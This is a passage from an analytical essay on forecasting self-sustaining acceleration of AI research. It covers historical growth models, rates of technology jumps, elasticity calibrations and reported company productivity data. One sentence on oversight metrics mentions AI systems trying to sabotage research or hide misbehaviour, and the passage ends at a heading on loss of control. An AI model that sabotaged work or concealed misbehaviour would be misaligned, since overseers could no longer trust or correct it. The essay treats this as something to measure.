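| 1 of 1 | 0.67 | 13.6% | 2.6% |
| None faced yet | 0.50 | 11.6% | 3.2% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.40 | 10.4% | 3.6% |
| 0 of 1 | 0.33 | 9.5% | 3.8% |

An indicator that has never faced a change gets a t of 0.5, which comes entirely from the starting assumption. A sceptic who thinks low survival rates are more probable might start from an average of 10%, for example by using the rule (s + 1)/(m + 10). Even this sceptic should learn something from a good record, because three survivals in three changes raise t from 0.1 to 0.31, and an alarm then raises the probability of the event to 9.2% instead of 6.4%.

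For AI, the record is very short. The ECI kept tracking capability through the change of 2024, while training compute alone became a poor guide, so the rule gives the ECI a t of 0.67 and training compute a t of 0.33. That difference comes from one observation. The rule treats each change as an independent test, so someone who counts the several changes of 2024 as three could give the ECI a t of 0.8 without any new evidence. But those changes came within a few months of one another and weren't independent.

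Luck can also produce a good record. If eight indicators each had an even chance of surviving each change, on average one would survive three in a row. The rule would then put its chance of surviving the next change at 0.8, when the true chance was 0.5.

The rule also assumes that the next change resembles the earlier ones. Suppose there is a 40% chance that handing research over to AI systems is like past changes of method, and that the link fails if it isn't. Three survivals in three changes then give t = 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Even a hundred survivals in a hundred changes couldn't raise t above 0.4. We can't judge whether 40% is reasonable by counting survivals, so some forecasters compare the new event with much larger transitions in history.

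### Two transitions in two million years

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits a model to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. In Hanson's preferred version, the economy has passed through three modes of growth, each with its own constant doubling time. He adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed relative to the previous mode |
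|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

The date for industry is so late because industry replaces the older economy very gradually in the model. If the next mode is faster by one of the three factors in the table, world output will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

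The precision is misleading. One of the three factors involves brain size, which Hanson admits isn't directly comparable with economic output, so that leaves two transitions. His alternative model, a simple sum of four growth terms, fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but it gives doubling times for the next mode from under three weeks to four years. In the December 2000 version of the paper, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

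The figure for hunting is also shaky. It assumes fairly steady growth from about 10,000 protohumans to 4 million people in 10,000 BC, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Hanson's only estimate between those endpoints is half a million people, around 750,000 BC. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, checked the source of that estimate and found an apparent arithmetic error. The source's figures for inhabited area and population density multiply to 9.65 million people, more than twice the population in 10,000 BC.

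Hanson backtested his models using only data up to 1900. The model that sums four terms predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the transition to industry in 2060 instead of 2020, but it estimated industry's doubling time at 6.4 years, close to the later estimate of 6.3. Hanson concludes that such models are better at estimating growth rates than dates.

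Industry was well under way by 1900, so this backtest resembles a test of an AI indicator on an ordinary capability jump. It can't show whether the method, applied in the age of farming, would have predicted industry.

### Forecasting the industrial revolution from 1700

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, tried that harder test. Roodman, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumed that the economy's growth rate depends on its size. Leaving out random shocks and a term for depreciation, his model is

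growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is world output and s is a constant. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46%. Growth of this kind reaches infinity in finite time, and the model's median date for that is 2047. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than recent history suggests, and that it could collapse as well as take off.

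To test the model, he fitted it only to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible paths to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of those paths. He repeated this for other dates, each time fitting the model to all the data up to the previous date. Output in 1870 and 1913 was again above the 90th percentile, while the four values since 1990 were low relative to the simulations. If the model were right, there would be only about a 1% chance of three such high values in a row anywhere among the 14 dates he tested.

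The model's forecast from 1700 was still far better than one that assumed no acceleration. Between 10,000 BC and 1820, output doubled about every 1,300 years on average. Someone who extended that average from 1820 would have expected output to rise 11% by 2019, but it rose 99-fold. The model gave about a one-in-twenty chance of growth as fast as what occurred by 1820. A forecaster who used it would have expected growth to speed up, but not so soon.

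The values since 1990 are probably low because higher output no longer leads to faster population growth. For most of history, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output further. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population and jokingly predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, because people in most of the world had fewer children as they became richer. The link between output and population had held for thousands of years, but it failed within a decade of the prediction. AI could restore the loop if companies spend their extra revenue on running more AI researchers, but that would be a new mechanism.

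The choice of data also affects the model's predictions. When Roodman applied the model to population alone, the median date for infinity moved from 2047 to 2175. When he applied it to output per person, it put the typical explosion before 6600 BC, which is plainly wrong.

Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues instead that productivity rises by steps of roughly constant size, and that the steps became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. A yearly rise of 2 is 2% growth when productivity is 100, but only 1% when it is 200. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that professional forecasts fit this pattern better than constant percentage growth. On this view, slowing percentage growth is normal and accelerations are rare breaks, whereas Roodman sees acceleration as the normal tendency and finds the recent slowdown surprising.

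### How often technologies jump

The research group AI Impacts counted jumps in individual technologies for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure that had been rising by 2 a year went from 600 to 800 in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

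A study of 38 trends found that 12 contained a clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Ten events caused these jumps, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is best read as an upper limit. Neither of the two AI trends contained a jump of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, though only two earlier years were available for comparison.

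Jumps of over a century's progress, including less clear ones, appeared in 11 of 16 trends in a single product feature, such as the height of buildings, but in none of the six trends closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. People work hard to improve what they care about most, which may leave fewer large gains to find suddenly. The sample is small, but it suggests that AI's overall usefulness is less likely to jump than a score on one narrow test.

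The size of a jump also depends on the curve researchers fit to the earlier data. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a straight-line or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply.

Self-sustaining acceleration would be a lasting change of pace, and a few of the trends include such a change. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. From 1987, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. These cases show that progress can change pace abruptly, but people did the research both before and after the change.

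Some jumps could have been predicted from measurements other than the one that jumped. In 1957, the first intercontinental missile suddenly made it possible to send a weapon across the Atlantic in under half an hour (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). A record of crossing times would have given no warning. But rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft, and a ballistic missile has to fly extremely fast to cross an ocean. Grace argues that anyone who followed both trends could plausibly have predicted the jump. AI forecasters may likewise get more warning from tracking the separate abilities that automated research requires than from tracking the overall pace of progress.

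### Slight speed-ups before large ones

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an AI system that makes researchers ten times as productive, someone will probably be able to build a somewhat worse one that makes them twice as productive, and many companies would want to use it. He therefore expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

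Humans came to dominate the planet although their brains differ only modestly from those of chimpanzees. Christiano explains this apparent counterexample by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to develop technology, so a small change could have a huge effect on that ability. AI developers, however, do try to make their systems useful. The low rate of jumps in measures close to a product's purpose fits his argument.

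If Christiano is right, an indicator of research speed should show some movement before self-sustaining acceleration is far advanced. How much warning this gives planners depends on how quickly the speed-up grows, which his argument about the order of events does not establish. Suppose AI makes research 10% faster now, and this gain doubles at regular intervals. Research would become ten times as fast as it would be without AI after about 6.5 doublings. That would take about six and a half years if the gain doubles every year, 26 months if it doubles every four months, and six and a half months if it doubles every month.

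A gradual change can also have an abrupt effect at a threshold. Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team tested in Chicago in December 1942. Let k be the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces on average. One neutron then leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. The total is 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. At k = 1 it no longer settles at any level. Each time Fermi's team pulled out a control rod a little further, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. Then they pulled it out another twelve inches, which brought k to 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reaction down.

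Someone who expected the neutron level to keep levelling off would have been badly wrong. Fermi correctly predicted that this time it wouldn't, because he understood how neutrons and uranium behave. The reactor shows that an outcome can change abruptly when its cause changes smoothly, and that an estimate of k can give warning when simply extending past readings doesn't. The equation also implies visible signs below the threshold, since the neutron level climbs steeply as k approaches 1. Yudkowsky doesn't offer the reactor as an argument that AI will behave the same way.

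### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad reaches a much more sceptical conclusion from the history of research. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim, which needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he thinks past research counts against it because good ideas usually become harder to find:

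- In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. In the 2000s it led to fewer than one.
- Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.
- Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18. Moore's law continued only because companies put far more labour and money into it.

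Thorstad also points out that growth can accelerate for a time and then flatten, as population growth did. An early speed-up therefore doesn't show that acceleration will last until machines far exceed human ability.

His examples show that each advance tends to take more work than the last, but whether progress accelerates depends on how much more. If chips doubled in power every two years, they doubled about 21.5 times in the 43 years to 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold over that period, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. In Yudkowsky's calculation, where engineers run on the chips they design, acceleration disappears only if each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. With a 14% rise, the time per doubling shrinks from 18 months to 10.3 and then 5.9, and the full series adds up to 42 months.

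This leaves out delays from factories and experiments, as well as the growing help engineers got from computers, so it isn't a forecast. But it shows that progress can accelerate despite a large fall in research productivity when the product of the research also does the research. A new drug doesn't help much in finding the next one, so the drug figures are a poor guide to this case.

Roodman makes a similar point about whole economies. If doubling labour and capital doubles output, doubling them while also improving technology more than doubles it. Growth can therefore accelerate even while each dollar of research yields less and less. In his estimates, the returns to investment in technology show no clear trend over the past 12,000 years.

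Thorstad's argument is stronger against the claim he discusses than against self-sustaining acceleration. AI progress could speed itself up for a year and then run into harder problems. Past diminishing returns are a good reason to expect such limits eventually, but they don't show whether the limits will come before or after the period an indicator is meant to warn about.

### Which past cases to compare

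Yudkowsky objects that people in this debate choose different past cases and so arrive at different futures. He describes three positions:

- In many problems in computer science, each further gain takes exponentially more computing power. If 1,000 units of work yield log(1,000), or 6.908, units of improvement, putting those units back in raises the yield only to 6.915. From cases like this, people conclude that self-improvement will fizzle out.
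- The world economy, which is full of intelligent people who reinvest what they earn, has grown roughly exponentially for decades. On this comparison, AI would raise the growth rate gradually.
- Human evolution didn't need exponentially more time to produce each large gain in mental ability. Someone who starts from this case expects an explosion, because an AI system could also reinvest its gains in a larger or faster "brain", which people have never been able to do.

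Yudkowsky wants each side to state which causes of growth it thinks the historical record rules out.

Forecasters who agree on the cases can still get very different priors, depending on the unit they count in. Hanson's two economic transitions took place over two million years, so counting in calendar years gives a chance of about 1 in 100,000 of another transition in any given decade. Hanson prefers to measure time by economic growth, and the hunting and farming modes each lasted about eight doublings of output. By Roodman's figures, output last doubled in 19 years, so a decade contains about half a doubling and the chance is about 6%. The unit also matters in AI Impacts' data, where clear jumps of more than a century's progress occurred in 32% of the trends, but only about once in a thousand years per trend.

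The choice of prior can matter more than the value of t. With t = 0.3, an alarm in the standing example has a likelihood ratio of 1.9, which raises a prior of 1% to 1.9% and a prior of 20% to 32%. With the prior fixed at 5%, moving t all the way from 0 to 1 raises the result only from 5% to 17%. Two people can therefore agree about an indicator and still disagree about whether its alarm justifies expensive precautions.

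The industrial revolution alone shows that a large and lasting acceleration is possible, so a prior of practically zero needs separate justification. Because different sets of past cases give different priors and none is clearly the right set, a forecaster should state the result for several of them instead of defending one.

### The record of the forecasters

Another way to choose a prior is to trust people who have forecast well before. This has the same problem as the backtest, except that the track record belongs to a person instead of an indicator. Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on long-term risks to humanity. Some were experts in particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. In the tournament's original results, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by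 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. Researchers used these answers to explore whether short-term accuracy goes with particular views of long-term risk, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The two groups' typical estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of eight, but their similar accuracy on these questions gives no reason to prefer one group's estimate.

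The test is limited because its 38 questions are less than a quarter of the total and are the ones with the earliest answers. They cover renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons as well as AI, and skill at predicting the spread of solar panels may reveal little about someone's judgement of AI. The questions about AI benchmarks are more relevant, because people who expect rapid AI progress should have predicted higher scores. But someone can predict those scores well and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of the systems that achieve them.

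## Measuring whether AI research has begun to sustain its own acceleration

The track records of forecasters and indicators both come from a period when people did nearly all AI research. Instead of extending those records, researchers can build the kind of causal model Yudkowsky asked for, one of the loop through which AI improves AI, and measure the loop's parts. If they succeed, they will be able to measure the loop's strength before it sustains itself, and the sceptic will be wrong to claim that nothing can substitute for a completed case.

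### The condition

In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an AI model of a given capability. AI capability, C, depends on A and on the computing power used for training. The rate of new improvements to A depends on human researchers, on C, and on how much people have already discovered.

As in the earlier example, acceleration sustains itself if a 1% rise in A raises the flow of discoveries by more than 1% while outside inputs stay fixed. This percentage response is an elasticity, and here it has two parts. Better algorithms directly make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with the research. The second effect passes through two steps, so its strength is the product of two elasticities. The condition becomes

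(direct effect of A on discovery) + (effect of C on discovery) × (effect of A on C) > 1

In an invented example, a 1% rise in A directly raises the flow of discoveries by 0.4% and raises capability by 1.0%, and a 1% rise in capability raises the flow by 0.5%. The total effect of A on the flow is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.9, which is below 1, so progress slows. Then AI systems learn to run whole experiments on their own, and a 1% rise in capability now raises the flow by 0.7%. The total becomes 0.4 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 1.1, and progress speeds up.

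Many years of data from before the change could establish the 0.5 precisely but show no sign of the 0.7, because no AI system in those years could run experiments. Data from after the change would also be slow to reveal it. If A triples in a year, the growth rate falls by about 10% when the total is 0.9 and rises by about 12% when it is 1.1. The detector that Ho and colleagues tested finds a sudden doubling within months, but with a total of 1.1 and A initially tripling each year, the growth rate would take about four and a half years to double.

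Outside inputs can hide the difference completely, because they can speed up progress even while the loop is too weak to sustain the acceleration. When the total is 0.9, extra staff and chips that raise the flow of discoveries by 12% a year cancel the slowdown, and AI companies have been doubling or tripling their staff each year.

### A rough calibration

To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power for experiments into one quantity, research effort. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The condition then needs three numbers:

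- The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. One estimate has efficiency tripling each year. Staff and chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold rise. This comes from the relation between models' training compute and their scores, on the assumption that better algorithms act like extra computing power.
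- The last number is the gain in research effort from one more ECI point, for which there is almost no evidence.

One ECI point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency (1/6.5). With a return of 1, keeping up the pace of progress then takes 15% more research effort. If the extra point itself adds more than that, progress accelerates without outside input. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the acceleration would sustain itself if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research more than 15% more productive.

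Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. They start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

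The fourfold figure is weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on research teams, in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% per point. The calculation also combines a productivity estimate for one model with the ECI score of another.

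Speeding up staff doesn't raise total research effort by the same factor either, because research also needs computing power. If labour makes up a third of research costs and is weighted by that share, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which works out to 3% per point.

These corrections all lower the estimate, but Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out the loop crossing the threshold soon. The 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. If the gain per point started at zero and rose steadily, it would have ended at about twice the average, or 18%, already above the threshold. With the more modest twofold gain in productivity, the final figure would have been about 9%.

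The threshold is uncertain too. The next table shows how it varies across estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite, with their other inputs unchanged.

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

The tenfold estimate would put the threshold below 9%. However, if research effort has been growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold in the main calibration rises to about 23%. Growth that fast is conceivable, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. We can't tell how much this matters without the starting share, because the increase could have been from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

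Another way to estimate the gain per ECI point uses the share of the research budget spent on running AI systems. According to older estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use, one more point improves an AI system as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of the old one. If that share is 10%, one more point adds only 1.5% to 3% to total research effort. Even with the higher estimate, the share would have to be about half for the gain to reach 15%. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this share, but a company could calculate it from its own accounts.

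### Whether chips hold back the loop

AI systems might propose thousands of ideas a day, but testing them still takes computing power. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input, here labour, can replace another, here computing power. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for a fixed amount of computing power, but if it is below 1, the fixed computing power limits research effort no matter how much labour is added. The table shows research effort in an invented case in which labour grows and computing power doesn't.

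| Research labour | Effort if the elasticity is 2 | Effort if the elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing power, a company that can easily substitute one for the other will buy much more computing power per employee. Their first estimate was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

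Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of frontier models, which means each realistic experiment takes more computing power. When they counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. AI research could then explode on fixed hardware only if discoveries made further discoveries so much easier that a constant human workforce would also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

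The data aren't enough to determine which version is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. A different constant ratio would leave their estimates unchanged, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because it is meant to track the number of frontier experiments, which the assumption holds constant. The size of the ratio is also disputed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

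An experiment would be more informative than more years of the same data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, varying the amount of AI labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

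A single capability score also doesn't show whether AI's own contribution has a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides that contribution into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. Acceleration lasts only if both improve fast enough. If AI keeps becoming more efficient but can do only 80% of the tasks, people soon become the bottleneck on the other 20%. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work.

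Tadepalli compares each rate of improvement with the growth of research staff. He estimates that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore multiplies efficiency by 2.1, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain progress. This corresponds to a return of 1.07, against a threshold of 1, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

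Capability is harder to measure because no public list shows which research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli infers capability from METR's time horizons and the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests. He calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives a return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

If the 60% figure holds, five doublings would leave only about 1% of the work that now needs people. At a recent doubling time of 131 days, that would take less than two years. The calculation assumes that the lengths of METR's test tasks are distributed like those of real research work, although METR chose its tasks for testing. It also assumes that the length of a task determines whether AI can do it, but a short decision about which project to abandon may be harder to automate than a week of routine programming.

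Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He cautions that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Both conditions held in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest improvement, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate differ by an order of magnitude. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, 49% is too high. But it also leaves out an explosion driven by AI systems that choose research directions better than the best people.

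Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI's help was strong enough to sustain acceleration over a recent period, while Tadepalli asks whether progress would keep accelerating in the long run if capability and efficiency continued to respond to research as they have in the past. Tadepalli's result may look more alarming, but the two results are compatible because the loop could be below the threshold today and still cross it later. Better data on the growth of algorithmic efficiency would greatly reduce the uncertainty in both papers.

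### What companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Several would help measure whether AI research has begun to sustain its own acceleration.

| Metric | Part of the loop it helps to measure | A reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Efficiency may improve at different rates on different tasks |
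| Share of computing power spent on running AI systems internally | Weight of AI labour in research effort | The share can also rise because the systems use more computing power for the same work |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | Replacement of people by machines | It also rises when companies run larger experiments |
| How researchers spend their time | Tasks that still need people | Staff may object to the monitoring |
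| Trials that compare people, AI systems and mixed teams | Effect of capability on research effort | Results depend on the tasks and the people chosen |

The list also includes benchmarks of research skills, but Chan and colleagues note that these may show automation getting closer without showing how far away it is. Other metrics, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour, track human oversight. If AI systems made more of the important decisions while more of their work was faulty, a company would have reason to worry even if the loop was too weak to sustain itself.

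Because companies may not want to publish such data, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments. Secrecy could become a bigger problem as the loop strengthens. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to restrict models that can do AI research to internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The sample was small and most of the people invited declined, but it included researchers at those companies.

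### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, compared with a few per cent before Claude Code appeared. It also reports that a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. Even a true eightfold gain in coding would speed up research much less. If coding takes 30% of a project's time, doing it eight times as fast leaves 74% of the original time, so the project goes only 1.36 times as fast.

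Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

The evidence on research judgement is thinner. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. Because Anthropic chose only moments at which the researcher had gone wrong, these figures can show improvement between models but not that Claude generally has better judgement than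 researchers.

In another test, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its research, up from below 1% between February and August 2026. Favaro and Wright calculated this share in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) by dividing the company's work on its models into 378 categories and weighting each by the staff time spent on it, as Tadepalli describes. Anthropic used its own models to rate the categories and has published only totals, so outsiders can't check individual categories.

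This share doesn't measure speed. If the 26% took no staff time and the rest took as long as before, the same staff could do at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much work. Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, so the total gain may be larger. The same increase in the share has a larger effect when the share is already high. Going from 0% to 10% raises the maximum output by 11%, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it. A steady rise in the share could therefore produce ever larger gains in research effort, until chips or another input became the bottleneck.

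Another test is whether a company's overall progress has doubled in speed and stayed at that pace. The doubling that METR reportedly estimated for Anthropic is evidence on the first part of that test. A sustained doubling would matter a great deal for anyone planning precautions, but a company could pass the test without self-sustaining acceleration, or fail it for years after such acceleration had begun. Suppose the total elasticity is 0.9, which is too low for acceleration to sustain itself, and a new AI system doubles research effort once. If algorithmic efficiency was tripling each year before, the faster pace would take about four and a half years to fall back to the old one, even with no further outside help. With a total elasticity of 1.1, which is high enough, and no such boost, progress would take the same four and a half years to reach twice its old pace.

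### Which links the past can test

ECI scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute across many orders of magnitude. Researchers can backtest this relation by fitting it to older models and checking it on newer ones. Using it to predict the effect of better algorithms also requires assuming that they raise capability in the same way as more compute. That assumption may not hold if algorithmic progress has been faster for the largest models than for small ones, as one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found.

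There are also past data on how research effort improves algorithms, although they are noisier. Tadepalli lists central estimates of the return to research of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. A forecaster could test whether these returns stayed stable within each field, but they fall on both sides of 1, so they don't show whether the return to AI research will be above or below 1 once AI systems do the research.

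There is little historical data on how AI capability affects research effort, because coding agents have been in wide use only since 2025. But companies can still test this link with upcoming models. Before each new model arrives, a company could predict how much it will speed up research, then give it to some teams and not others. A new model every few months would allow regular tests, and each would measure the same kind of work the forecast is about.

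No backtest can check whether the elasticities will stay as measured. The return to research in the 15% calibration comes from a period of steady growth, and Cunningham and colleagues don't expect that relation to hold if AI pushes progress off its steady path. They also describe how acceleration could begin and then fade. If two parts of a training process each use half of the computing power and AI can improve only one, total use can fall by at most half. AI might also speed up tasks that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without improving the broader abilities that matter in the economy.

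The time needed to complete the loop could also limit progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this the generation time and shows that capability can't become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a new model always takes at least a month, for example, there can be at most twelve generations in a year. Each generation could still bring a much larger improvement than the last, so the limit rules out a mathematical explosion but not dangerously fast progress. Developers could record the generation time directly.

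Measuring the loop therefore reduces the problem of transfer but doesn't remove it. A backtest on past jumps has to remain valid when AI systems take over research altogether, while each measurement of the loop only has to remain valid until the next one. How much safety this provides depends on how often companies measure. The share of research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter within six months, so a yearly estimate could miss most of the change.

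### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Even frequent measurements describe only what AI can already do, and choosing research directions is among the tasks on which they provide the least evidence. In the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks that AI can't do at all, Erdil recommends reasoning from principles, using factors such as how much computing power the human brain uses, how much training data exists, and how easily a computer can check the results.

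Past extrapolations about AI have failed. In 2013, a well-known study of automation assumed that computers could only follow rules that programmers had written for every situation. Later in the decade, economists described AI as a technology for making predictions, just before it began to generate text and images. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do mentioned neither programming nor mathematics. If forecasters in 2016 had measured only the abilities in that table, they would have missed the ones that now drive AI's contribution to AI research.

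Erdil also estimates the chance of reaching human-level AI by the end of the decade. The brain shows that some learning algorithm can reach human ability with about 10^24 operations of training. The largest AI models had already exceeded that amount, but developers lack the algorithm. He assumes that finding it would take between the computing power people have used so far, perhaps 10^30 operations, and an upper limit of 10^45, based on the whole of evolution, with each power of ten equally likely. If the total used grows 1,000-fold by then, it covers three of the 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but argues that the true chance is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

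Starting at 10^26, the lower end of Erdil's range, reduces the 20% to 16%. The assumption that each power of ten is equally likely matters more, and nobody can test it on past cases. His examples are also one-sided, because he lists failed extrapolations but no failed forecasts from principles. The most famous forecast from principles in his essay, Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, has not yet reached its target date.

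Erdil's argument gives forecasters a reason to consider a range of scenarios alongside the research loop's measured elasticities. In the invented example, the loop's total is 0.9 as long as AI needs people to choose its experiments. A forecaster might see a 20% chance that AI will learn to choose them within two years, and expect the total to rise to 1.1 if it does. That forecaster should plan for a 20% chance of crossing the threshold this way, even if every measurement so far has been 0.9.

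## Partial precedents for a loss of control

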